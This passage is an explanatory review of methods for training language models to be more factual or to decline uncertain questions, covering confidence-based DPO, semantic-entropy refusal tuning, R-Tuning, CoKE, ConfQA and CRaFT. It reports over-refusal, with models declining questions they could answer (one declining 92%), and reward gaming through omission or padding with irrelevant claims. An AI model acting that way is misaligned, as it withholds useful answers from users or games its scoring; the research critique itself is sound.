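Tian and colleagues worked with the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2. The models had two tasks: to write a short biography of a well-known person, and to answer a question about a common medical condition. Building the training data takes six steps:

1. The model writes several drafts for each prompt, ten per biography and six per medical question.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each draft into claims that contain one fact each.
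3. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question that the claim would answer.
4. Llama 1 answers each question 20 times.
5. A program groups the matching answers and computes the claim's score, which is either the maximum or the expected confidence defined earlier.
6. The draft's score is the average over its claims. In each pair of drafts for the same prompt, the higher-scoring draft becomes the preferred one, and ties drop out.

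Ten drafts make 45 pairs, so the 288 people in the training set yield up to 12,960 pairs. The 900 medical prompts yield up to 13,500.

The questions in step 3 need to be specific. Asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", a model might answer "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, and its confidence would be low only because the question was vague. GPT-3.5 was therefore instructed to write questions such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"

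The score depends on the question, not on the draft's answer to it. In the earlier bridge example, a draft that gives 1955 and one that gives 1953 both lead to the question of when the bridge opened, so both get the same maximum confidence, 0.6, and the method can't favor either year. It can, however, steer the model towards subjects on which its answers agree and away from those on which they vary.

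### The training loss

DPO adjusts the model to minimise

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred draft and y_l is the other one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to a draft, π_ref is the probability from the frozen starting model, and E is the average over all pairs. σ is the same function as in the probes, and β again sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Tian and colleagues had already fine-tuned the starting model on all the drafts.

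When training begins, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred draft and halves that of the other, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × log 4, about 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63.

The loss uses only the order of the two scores. A pair with scores of 0.80 and 0.79 gets the same label as a pair with 0.80 and 0.55, although 20 samples can't reliably distinguish 0.80 from 0.79. The scores come from a frozen model and do not change during training, so the model being trained can't raise them by changing how it answers the questions in step 4.

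### Why averaging rewards omission

Suppose one draft makes three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another makes four with 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The averages are 0.80 and 0.55, so the first draft ranks higher. If the confidences are calibrated, this is the right choice, because the first draft should contain on average 2.4 true claims and 0.6 false ones, while the second should contain 2.2 true and 1.8 false.

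But deleting the two doubtful claims from the second draft raises its average to 0.85, so it beats the first draft, although it would be expected to contain only 1.7 true claims. Deleting the 0.8 claim as well raises the average to 0.9. Any claim below a draft's current average lowers the score, even if it is 70% likely to be true, so the highest-scoring biography is one sentence stating the fact the model is surest of. In practice, training stops well short of that because the model has to choose among drafts it would plausibly write, and β keeps it near its starting point.

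Adding up the claims instead of averaging them would remove the incentive. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses the reward

r = Σ (z − ε)

where z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and ε is a fixed cost per claim. Including a claim pays off when its chance of being right exceeds ε. With confidences in place of z and ε at 0.5, the three-claim draft scores 0.9, the two-claim draft 0.7 and the four-claim draft 0.2. This is the threshold score that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with t = ε and everything multiplied by 1 − ε. However, *Think Through Uncertainty* gets its z values from correctness labels. A version based on confidence would need calibrated confidences, because it compares each one with a fixed number.

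Rewarding additional claims can instead lead a model to include irrelevant ones. FactGRPO, a reinforcement learning method, divides the number of supported claims by the total number plus one, so an answer with one claim scores 0.5 if that claim is supported, while an answer with ten supported claims out of ten scores 0.91. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained this way and found that 36% of its biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt.

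### What training on agreement achieved

Tian and colleagues tested their models on questions about 125 people and 100 medical conditions absent from the training data. They counted correct and wrong facts with FActScore, a program that splits a text into claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. The table gives the average counts per answer for the versions trained on confidence. Llama 2 Chat is Meta's conversational version of Llama 2 and had already been trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences.

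| Model and training | Biographies, correct / wrong facts | Share correct | Medical answers, correct / wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, drafts only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 69.6% | 10.0 / 6.9 | 60.0% |
| Llama 1, maximum confidence | 9.7 / 2.4 | 81.9% | 11.5 / 5.6 | 66.8% |
| Llama 1, expected confidence | 10.8 / 3.3 | 79.0% | 11.5 / 6.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 2, drafts only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7% |
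| Llama 2, maximum confidence | 11.7 / 3.5 | 78.3% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 70.6% |
| Llama 2, expected confidence | 12.7 / 3.7 | 79.7% | 12.8 / 5.2 | 71.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat, no further training | 21.4 / 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 61.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, maximum confidence | 19.1 / 5.0 | 79.5% | 12.6 / 7.2 | 62.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, expected confidence | 18.8 / 5.1 | 78.4% | 11.5 / 6.4 | 63.9% |

The biographies show the omission effect. With maximum confidence, Llama 1 dropped 4.1 wrong facts per biography and 3.8 correct ones. If each wrong fact cancels one correct fact, the average biography's score barely changed, from 7.0 before training to 7.3 after. If each wrong fact cancels three correct ones, the score rose from −6.1 to 2.5. The tuned model could still get basic facts wrong. For example, a sample biography of Greta Gerwig dated her 2017 film *Lady Bird* to 2012.

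Omission can't explain the medical results, since Llama 1 gave more correct facts and fewer wrong ones in answers of about the same length. Part of the gain may come from answers that kept closer to the question, because in the medical test a fact had to be relevant as well as true to count as correct. (GPT-3.5 judged the relevance.)

For Llama 2 Chat the gains were small, and with maximum confidence the medical answers contained more wrong facts than before. This may be because the confidence scores came from Llama 1, which answered the questions in step 4 in all of these experiments. Only the Llama 1 rows therefore show a model trained on its own confidence. The plain Llama 2 model still gained about 10 points on biographies from Llama 1's scores. Perhaps the scores largely reflect how widely known a fact is, which would be similar for two models trained on similar text.

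GPT-3.5 supplied no answers, but its help with steps 2 and 3 mattered. Tian and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, in which a standard program picks out the names in a draft and Llama 1 generates each one again in place. With maximum confidence, this version raised Llama 1's share of correct facts from 69.6% to 74.2% on biographies, but only from 60.0% to 60.5% on medical answers.

### The variant that checks Wikipedia

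The paper's headline figures, reductions of 53% and 50% in the error rate, come from a variant that scores each draft by the share of its claims that the relevant Wikipedia article supports, rather than by the model's confidence. The remaining steps are the same. After this training, Llama 2's biographies averaged 19.3 correct and 2.8 wrong facts (88.0% correct), and its medical answers averaged 13.3 and 3.0 (80.9%). The headline reductions are relative to Llama 2 Chat. Calculated from the percentages of correct facts, they are 47% for biographies and 50% for medical answers. Scoring drafts by expected confidence reduced Llama 2's error rate by about 10% for biographies and 24% for medical answers, also relative to Llama 2 Chat.

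Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to label the training pairs and to grade the results, so they also had people check 25 texts per model. For Llama 1, human-rated accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical answers. They did not report a human check of the versions trained on confidence.

### Judging the claim itself

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Alignment for Factuality* that agreement among samples depends too much on what a model can produce, and that a model may recognise a false claim it would still write. Their method keeps the claims, questions, averaging and DPO, but replaces agreement among 20 answers with P(True), the probability the model gives to the draft's claim being true. Two drafts that give different years for the same bridge can now get different scores.

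In preliminary tests, P(True) was overconfident, so Zhang and colleagues first trained the model to judge answers better. The model answered about 82,000 questions, about 50,000 from Wikipedia and the rest from a collection of multiple-choice tests. A second program compared each answer with the known correct one, and the researchers then trained the model to raise the probability of the right verdict, true or false, relative to the wrong one. On MMLU, the AUROC for telling a correct option from a random incorrect one rose from 0.60 to 0.67. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it rose from 0.51 to 0.59.

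The table shows what happened to biographies. Zhang and colleagues ran the maximum-confidence method of Tian and colleagues as a comparison.

| Training | Llama 1, correct / wrong facts | Share correct | Llama 2, correct / wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 / 16.9 | 30.7% | 8.8 / 12.7 | 40.5% |
| Agreement among samples | 11.0 / 21.3 | 30.9% | 12.6 / 16.2 | 42.7% |
| P(True), untrained judge | 6.2 / 13.2 | 31.3% | 8.5 / 11.2 | 42.7% |
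| P(True), trained judge | 8.5 / 13.5 | 38.3% | 12.1 / 14.4 | 46.5% |

With the extra training, P(True) added 7.6 points for Llama 1 and 6.0 for Llama 2, while neither signal added more than 2.2 points without it. Most of the gain on biographies came from the version that had learned from correct answers, although Zhang and colleagues describe their framework as needing no external knowledge or human intervention. The correct answers did not come from the biography task, so the method may still suit subjects without an answer key.

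Even the best version made Llama 2's biographies longer and added an average of 1.8 wrong facts to each. Their score improved from −3.8 to −2.3 when deducting one point per wrong fact, but worsened slightly, from −29.1 to −31.2, when deducting three.

The re-run of the agreement method did much worse than the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because they used too few training prompts. The re-run also made the biographies longer, with more correct and more wrong facts, so training on averaged confidence doesn't always shorten a text. The formula rewards omitting facts, but the effect depends on which drafts the model has to choose from.

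On TruthfulQA, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of short answers that were both true and informative. With the untrained judge, this share rose from 39.0% to 41.1% for Llama 2, but only because more answers were informative. The share of true answers fell from 50.4% to 44.5%. With the trained judge, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose to 53.4%, and the share of true answers rose to 55.1%.

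### Successors that check claims against outside evidence

Several methods from 2026 keep the claim-by-claim design but use factual labels instead of the model's confidence. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) starts from ordinary preference pairs and uses true-or-false labels to swap the two answers when the preferred one contains the error. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, but recommends keeping a loss based on correct answers because consistency alone has trivial solutions, such as giving every question the same answer.

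*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A program called VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step against web search results, and the step gets a "reliable" or "unreliable" label. GPT-5 then edits the final answer so that it uses only the reliable steps. After fine-tuning on about 5,000 such examples, the model writes the labels itself and can explore doubtful steps in its reasoning while leaving them out of its answer.

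Luo and colleagues report a score that combines the share of correct claims with their number, so it penalizes omissions. Averaged over five benchmarks, the score rose from 65.6 to 69.1 for Qwen3 8B and from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Direct reinforcement learning on the VeriScore results left Qwen3 8B's score nearly unchanged, at 65.2. However, VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so some of the improvement may reflect which claims VeriScore marks as correct rather than greater accuracy.

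A reproduction study by Amatya and colleagues gives reason for caution about such gains. They rebuilt five methods, not including that of Tian and colleagues, and could not fully reproduce any of them. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and compared the results on four common tasks. Apart from two results on long texts, no method did significantly better than the model without this training. One of the five, FAITH, uses the model's own confidence. It estimates whether the model knows something, based on repeated answers and their semantic entropy, and writes that estimate into the prompt. In the reproduction, FAITH lost about 25 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA and answered long-form prompts with a single word, because its training targets were short reference answers. Amatya and colleagues could not match every original set-up, and their FactGRPO run had a tenth of the published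 training steps.

### Model-written text against factual text

A more obvious way to make a model factual is to fine-tune it on accurate text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), from the University of Washington and Stanford, compares this with fine-tuning on the model's own drafts with doubtful claims removed. The experiments cover biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms.

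For the model-written data, the model wrote ten drafts per subject, and another model split them into claims. One filter kept the claims supported by the matching Wikipedia text, and the other kept those that a probe on the model's activations classified as true. A third model joined the remaining claims into a new text, or wrote a refusal if none remained. The model was then trained on these texts with supervised fine-tuning, without preference pairs or DPO. Each training text contained the same number of claims under every filter, so that differences in length would not determine the outcome.

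The table gives the percentage of correct claims in biographies of people who were not in the training data.

| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Model-written, random claims | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Model-written, claims supported by Wikipedia | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Model-written, claims accepted by the probe | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

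The probe filter did best in all nine combinations of model and subject. It beat the Wikipedia filter by 0.1 to 7.9 points, even though the training texts it produced were less accurate. Keeping only the Wikipedia claims that the probe accepted also raised Mistral's result on biographies from 54.9% to 66.9%.

Keeping claims at random produced about half of the total improvement for Mistral and Gemma and about a third for Llama 2 (see the row for random claims), so much of the gain came from writing less. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to between 10 and 11, and the share of requests it declined rose from 1% to 29%. Multiplying the averages suggests that a biography contained roughly 19 correct claims and 44 wrong ones before training, and roughly 8 correct and between 2 and 3 wrong afterwards.

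The paper describes the probe's outputs as the model's internal beliefs, but the probe was trained on labels that came from Wikipedia texts about a separate set of subjects (250 people, for biographies), so the method needs some outside facts. The outputs may also reflect more than confidence. In a sample of claims on which the two filters disagreed, those that only the probe accepted were shorter and less detailed. Vague claims are easier to get right, so a model trained on them may become more accurate partly by being less specific.

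### Why unfamiliar facts might do harm

Surprisingly, training on accurate text helps less than training on a model's own partly false drafts. The usual explanation is that fine-tuning a model on a fact it doesn't know also teaches it to state things without knowing them. Researchers including Leo Gao and John Schulman suggested this between 2021 and 2023, and Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

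They first measured what PaLM 2-S, a Google model, already knew. For each question, they collected 170 answers under ten prompts. A fact counted as unknown if none of the answers was correct, and as highly known if the model's most probable answer was correct under every prompt. Two categories lay in between. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

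The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and they did little harm until it had learned them. A simple formula fitted the test accuracy well, explaining 86% of its variation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half the training set is known and half is unknown, the formula gives 40.6% once the model has learned the known half and 36.4% once it has learned the whole set.

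Training on unknown facts alone did the most damage. Accuracy on highly known facts was 95.6% when training stopped at the best point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. The harm also extended to other kinds of questions, so training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at answering who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence for the habit explanation. The best training data were facts the model got right under some prompts and wrong under others, rather than highly known facts. These experiments used one model and short answers.

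Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* and found a similar loss. Trained on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, Qwen 2.5 1.5B reached 93% accuracy on known facts outside the training set, then lost about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy didn't fall.

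Kaplan and colleagues doubt that a habit of asserting things is the main cause. Such a habit should form regardless of what the new facts are about, so they tested this by teaching the model invented facts about two kinds of name. Invented names that resembled real ones, such as a place called Bergadena, caused errors about real places, and more facts caused more errors. Random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost none, even with a million new facts. They conclude that new facts mainly overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way. Consistent with this, the loss of old facts shrank to about 2 points when they penalized the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself.

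This weakens the habit explanation but doesn't rule it out. A model might learn to make things up about odd-looking codes without doing the same for ordinary names. Kaplan and colleagues also count only errors on questions the model used to answer correctly, which leaves out fabrications about things it never knew. Either explanation would account for the advantage of model-written text, since a model's own drafts contain few facts that are new to it.

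Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the model answered 59% of the test questions at the best stopping point and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 passes through the training data, it answered 56% with the same accuracy, while the accuracy of the model trained on the real answers fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

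## Training the model to decline when it is uncertain

Gekhman and colleagues used an answer key to decide which training questions should get the answer "I don't know". The model's own uncertainty can replace the key. A developer asks the model each of a few thousand questions several times and measures how much its answers vary. If the answers to a question vary a lot, the developer uses "I don't know" as the training answer, and otherwise keeps the model's own answer. After fine-tuning on these examples, the model answers or declines in a single reply, so users don't need to sample it repeatedly.

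### Building the training set

Tjandra and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B Instruct. They took questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and BioASQ (biomedical questions), and removed any supporting passages. Each collection supplied 2,000 questions for training and 500 for validation. Every training question goes through the same steps:

1. The model answers once at temperature 0.1, which gives its standard answer.
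2. It answers ten more times at temperature 1.
3. A second model groups the ten answers by meaning, and a program computes their semantic entropy.
4. If the entropy exceeds a threshold τ, the target is "I don't know the answer". Otherwise the target is the standard answer.

Supervised fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to produce the targets. Tjandra and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and memory. It trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

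The ten answers about the bridge had an entropy of 0.90, so the target would be "I don't know the answer" if τ were 0.75 and "1955" if τ were 1. The recipe doesn't use the bridge's actual opening date, so if the model had answered "1953" all ten times, the entropy would be zero and the model would be trained to say "1953" again, whether or not that was correct.

Each training target starts with either a refusal or an answer, so the model must choose whether to decline before it writes anything. This is close to estimating P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, except that the training signal is disagreement rather than error.

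### What the threshold trades

Tjandra and colleagues tried nine entropy thresholds, from 0.25 to 2.25 in equal steps. At 0.25, the model is trained to decline a question if even one of its ten answers differs from the rest, because a nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.33. At 2.25, it is trained to decline only when all ten answers differ. Lowering the threshold removes more wrong answers from the model's later output, but also more correct answers.

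For each method that uses a threshold, a model was trained at every setting, and the one with the lowest accuracy-engagement distance (AED) on the validation questions was kept. Choosing the threshold this way requires correct answers, so the whole procedure is not quite label-free, although it needs only a few hundred checked answers rather than a few thousand.

AED is lenient towards guesses, so a hospital would probably want a stricter threshold than the one AED selects. The hospital would have to retrain the model to get one, because the threshold is part of the model's weights. If it instead sampled answers and measured their entropy directly, it could change the threshold at any time.

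### What the training achieved

The table gives the average AED (lower is better) on validation questions from the same collections as the training data. Each average covers five training sets, namely the four collections and a mixture of three of them.

| Training | Sentence-length answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.380 | 0.467 |
| Semantic entropy, answers grouped by Llama 3 70B | 0.364 | 0.428 |
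| Semantic entropy, answers grouped by DeBERTa | 0.411 | 0.427 |
| Correctness labels (R-Tuning) | 0.399 | 0.469 |
| Entropy over exact strings (R-Tuning-U) | 0.521 | 0.438 |

DeBERTa is a much smaller language model that researchers often use to judge entailment. When DeBERTa was used for this, the sentence-length answers were worse than without any training.

The paper's introduction claims "up to 30.1% reduction in hallucination rates" for longer answers. That figure is the difference in AED between R-Tuning-U, a rival method (0.521), and the paper's own method (0.364). Compared with the original model, the paper's method lowered AED by about 4% for sentences and 8% for short answers. AED is also not a hallucination rate, because it counts correct answers the model failed to give as well as wrong ones.

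R-Tuning-U is a weak baseline when the answers are sentences. Because it ignores the meaning of the answers, it treats most questions as uncertain, and the model learns to decline most of them. On BioASQ its AED was 0.654, close to the 0.71 of a model that never answers.

More than half of the average gain over the original model came from SQuAD, where AED fell from 0.588 to 0.543 for sentences and from 0.708 to 0.593 for short answers. On TriviaQA with short answers, AED rose slightly, from 0.250 to 0.251. For a model that never declines, AED is its error rate, so Llama 3 was getting about three-quarters of the TriviaQA questions right and can't have had many guesses worth dropping. SQuAD questions, asked without their passages, are much harder, so there were more wrong answers for refusals to remove.

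### R-Tuning: labels against raw entropy

The two competing methods come from *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier attempt to teach models to say when they don't know an answer. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who trained models on P(True).) R-Tuning has the model answer each training question once and compares its answer with the correct one. Each training example then contains the question, the correct answer, a question asking whether the model is sure, and the reply "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong.

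The target contains the correct answer even when the model didn't know it. If a bridge dates from 1955 and the model says 1953, the target would be "1955", followed by "I am unsure". Gekhman's results suggest that this is risky because it trains the model on unfamiliar facts. Tjandra and colleagues tested a variant that replaces the answer with a refusal.

R-Tuning-U instead chooses the "unsure" questions by entropy. The model answers each question ten times, and R-Tuning-U labels the half of the questions with the highest entropy "I am unsure", regardless of how much the model knows. It sorts the questions by the model's uncertainty but still needs an answer key, because the training text includes the correct answers.

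Zhang, Diao and colleagues compared entropy with labels on LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using average precision. This is the average share of correct answers at successive points down a list ranked from most to least confident. It is high when the correct answers come first. On questions from the training domains, entropy did better in four of six comparisons. The differences on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, were at most one point. On MMLU, entropy was 5.6 points better for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.9 points worse for the 13-billion-parameter model.

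Zhang, Diao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary answers, then sampled ten answers to each test question and used the share of the most common one as confidence. With LLaMA 13B on ParaRel, this method reached an average precision of 89.4, surprisingly lower than R-Tuning-U's 95.4. They suggest that learning to predict uncertainty also improves how the model represents easy questions. Part of the gap may simply arise because ten samples can produce at most ten levels of confidence, which leaves many answers tied, while R-Tuning-U's score comes from probabilities and varies continuously.

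### A signal from a single answer

Sampling ten answers to every training question takes a lot of compute. *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the token probabilities of one answer. Its method, CoKE, takes the lowest of these probabilities as the model's confidence in the answer. With an average over all the tokens, high probabilities on some tokens can hide a low probability on another.

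CoKE also avoids a single cut-off. Chen and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA training questions by confidence. They trained Llama 2 Chat to admit ignorance on the bottom 10% and keep its answer on the top 20%, and discarded the rest, which left about 23,000 training examples.

Each question appears in three forms: one asks whether the model knows the answer, one asks for the answer, and one asks whether the model is sure of an answer it has given. A second term in the loss penalises disagreement among the three:

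L = L_answers + Σ (P(y_i | x_i) − P(y_j | x_j))²

Here x_i is one form of the question, y_i is the matching reply, and the sum runs over pairs of forms. With this term, the 7-billion-parameter model took a consistent position across the three forms on 85% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 42% without it. Its ability to separate known from unknown questions hardly changed.

To measure that ability, Chen and colleagues split the test questions into those the original model got right and those it got wrong. The table shows how many of the first group the model still answered correctly after training, and how many of the second it declined or answered correctly. In the label-based version's training data, the target was the correct answer where the original model had been right and "Unknow" elsewhere.

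| Model and training | Right answers kept | Errors avoided | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, token probability (CoKE) | 76.1% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, correctness labels | 80.8% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B, token probability (CoKE) | 71.6% | 74.9% | 73.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B, correctness labels | 82.5% | 81.6% | 82.0% |

The 7-billion-parameter model originally answered 45.2% of the questions correctly. With CoKE, it kept 76.1% of those correct answers, which is 34.4% of all questions. Per hundred questions, it lost nearly 11 correct answers but avoided about 41 of the original 55 errors.

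### ConfQA: correct answers and a cautious prompt

The largest reductions in error come from ConfQA, a fine-tuning method from Meta described in *ConfRAG* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Llama 3.1 70B answered 3,000 simple questions, and Llama 3.1 405B checked its responses against the known answers. The 70B model was then trained to give the correct answer to the questions it had got right and to say "I am unsure about the answer" to those it had got wrong.

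The questions all come from DBPedia, a database of facts, and each asks for one attribute of one thing, such as the director of a film. A third concern popular subjects, a third less popular ones, and a third obscure ones. Huang and colleagues argue that simple facts let the model learn about its confidence without the distraction of harder reasoning. When they trained the model on MMLU questions instead, it declined to answer 90% of the DBPedia test questions.

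The method also adds the sentence "Answer only if you are confident", called the dampening prompt, to the instructions during both training and use. The table shows the separate effects of the prompt and the training on DBPedia test questions.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.0% | 26.0% | 22.0% | 26.0 |
| Untrained, with dampening prompt | 47.0% | 26.2% | 26.8% | 20.8 |
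| ConfQA, prompt in training only | 49.0% | 17.5% | 33.5% | 31.5 |
| ConfQA, prompt in use only | 36.0% | 13.8% | 50.2% | 22.2 |
| ConfQA, prompt in both | 31.5% | 5.2% | 63.3% | 26.3 |
| Correct answers as all targets, prompt in both | 48.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | −1.2 |

Without training, the prompt removed correct answers but no errors. After training, the same prompt cut errors from 17.5% to 5.2%, so the model had learned to connect the instruction with something that tracks its knowledge. Training the model on the correct answer to every question nearly doubled its errors (last row), which supports the warning about unfamiliar facts.

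Huang and colleagues report that ConfQA reduces hallucination from 20–40% of questions to below 5%. This holds on three of their four short-answer tests and narrowly fails on DBPedia. However, the model also lost between about a quarter and three-quarters of its correct answers across the four tests. On DBPedia, ConfQA with the prompt removed 20.8 wrong answers per hundred questions but also lost 20.5 correct ones. On SimpleQA, correct answers fell from 20.0% to 4.9% while errors fell from 35.9% to 2.1%.

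Whether to use the prompt depends on how much harm an error does. On DBPedia, adding it to the trained model removes 12.3 errors and 17.5 correct answers per hundred questions, so it is worth using only if an error does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A developer can add or remove the prompt without retraining the model, which isn't possible with Tjandra's method.

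A model that relies on an instruction to decline may stop declining when the instruction is missing. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained with an instruction to admit ignorance in half of its prompts. When the test prompts left the instruction out, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. ConfQA, however, kept part of its benefit without the prompt.

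Huang and colleagues mainly intend a refusal to trigger a search, so declining a question the model could have answered does less harm. On CRAG, a set of simple and complex factual questions, searching only when ConfQA declined gave 62.3% correct answers, compared with 61.1% when the system always searched, and cut the median response time from 1.9 to about 1.3 seconds. But the error rate rose to 23.5%, from 4.4% for ConfQA alone, because the model that read the search results often got the answer wrong.

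### Does uncertainty teach better than correctness?

Tjandra and colleagues conclude that semantic entropy is a clearer training signal than correctness. When Llama 3 70B grouped the answers for the entropy calculation, entropy beat correctness labels in all ten of their in-domain comparisons. But the set-up favored entropy, because the labels came from grading by Llama 3 8B, a model almost nine times smaller. When DeBERTa grouped the answers instead, labels did better on sentence-length answers. The researchers also chose the entropy method's threshold from nine options, using the same questions that produced its reported score, whereas the label method had no threshold to tune.

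Other groups found the reverse. In Chen's experiments, labels beat token probability by 4.4 and 8.7 points, even though the paper set out to promote token probability. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, retrained both R-Tuning and Tjandra's method as baselines for their own method, so they had no obvious stake in which of the two did better. Their score, from 0 to 100, is high only if a model keeps its right answers and declines the questions it used to get wrong. On ParaRel, labels scored 79.0 and semantic entropy 76.6 with Llama 3 8B, and 82.7 and 76.5 with Qwen2.5 7B. Asking Qwen whether it was sure, with some worked examples but no training, scored 80.2, which was also higher than semantic entropy.

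Labels identify errors that the model repeats every time, which entropy misses. But two questions that leave the model equally unsure can get opposite targets because one of its guesses happened to be right. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, looked for such cases by comparing the model's hidden states for different questions. Many questions marked "I don't know" had hidden states almost identical to those of questions whose answers stayed in the training set.

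Their remedy, called CRaFT, uses both signals. It keeps the answers that are right and most certain, trains refusals on those that are wrong and least certain, and drops most of the rest. The methods differ in what they do with the two mixed cases:

| Training signal | Right, consistent | Right, varying | Wrong, consistent | Wrong, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Answer | Answer | Decline | Decline |
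| Semantic entropy | Answer | Decline | Repeat the error | Decline |
| Both (CRaFT) | Answer | Mostly leave out | Mostly leave out | Decline |

Choosing questions this way left far fewer pairs of near-identical questions with conflicting targets. This result suggests that uncertainty is more useful for filtering labels than for replacing them.

On questions like those in training, good labels usually work at least as well as uncertainty, so the evidence does not show that training on uncertainty works better in general. The stronger argument for uncertainty is that it works when the correct answers are not available. Chen and colleagues also found that it mostly did better than labels on unfamiliar question sets.

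### Over-refusal

All these methods also make the model decline some questions it would have answered correctly, which researchers call over-refusal. Zhu and colleagues report that after label-based training, accuracy fell from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, a loss of more than a third of the correct answers in each case. The corresponding loss was 24% for CoKE with the smaller Llama 2 model and 39% for ConfQA on DBPedia. These figures come from different models and questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but losing a fifth or more of the correct answers seems normal.

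Weak models can learn to decline almost every question. When Huang and colleagues applied ConfQA to Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the model declined 92% of the DBPedia questions. Its errors fell from 76.0% to 1.8%, and its correct answers fell from 19.5% to 6.0%. This is a great improvement by most scores that penalize wrong answers, but few people would want to use a model that declines so often.

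Zhu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to conflicting targets and also to changes in the model during training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the MMLU questions it already answered most correctly and confidently, then tested it again on the rest. Among questions where the correct option had started with a probability below one half, 69% improved. If the training set still gives "I don't know" as the target answer for such questions, the model learns to decline questions it has become better able to answer. Their method, CRaFT, therefore does this preliminary fine-tuning first and removes from the refusal set the questions whose scores rise.

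Safety training can add to the problem if it comes before abstention training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models both to decline questions they couldn't answer and to refuse harmful requests. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced correct answers and general ability, while teaching them second preserved both. Developers who add abstention training to a model that already has safety training would be using the order that caused these losses.

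Tests that contain only unanswerable questions cannot reveal over-refusal, because a model that declined everything would score 100%. R-Tuning made LLaMA 13B decline 96% to 98% of the questions in three such sets, which include false premises and invented concepts. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a more informative two-pass procedure. The model may decline questions in the first pass but must answer those questions in the second. The share it then gets right shows how many of the declined questions it could have answered.

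### Rewarding refusal answer by answer

Semantic entropy gives one verdict for a whole question. An and Xu's own method, FISCORE, instead judges each sampled answer separately and uses reinforcement learning. The model writes ten answers to a question and adds "sure" or "unsure" to each. A program groups the answers by meaning, and the confidence reward for an answer is

R = 1 if its group has at least 5 members and the model wrote "sure"
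R = 1 if its group has fewer than 5 members and the model wrote "unsure"
R = 0 otherwise

For the bridge, "1955, sure" earns the reward because six of the ten answers are 1955. "1953, unsure" also earns it, but "1953, sure" does not. Training compares each answer's total reward with the average for the ten and makes the above-average answers more probable. When the model is in use, "unsure" counts as declining to answer.

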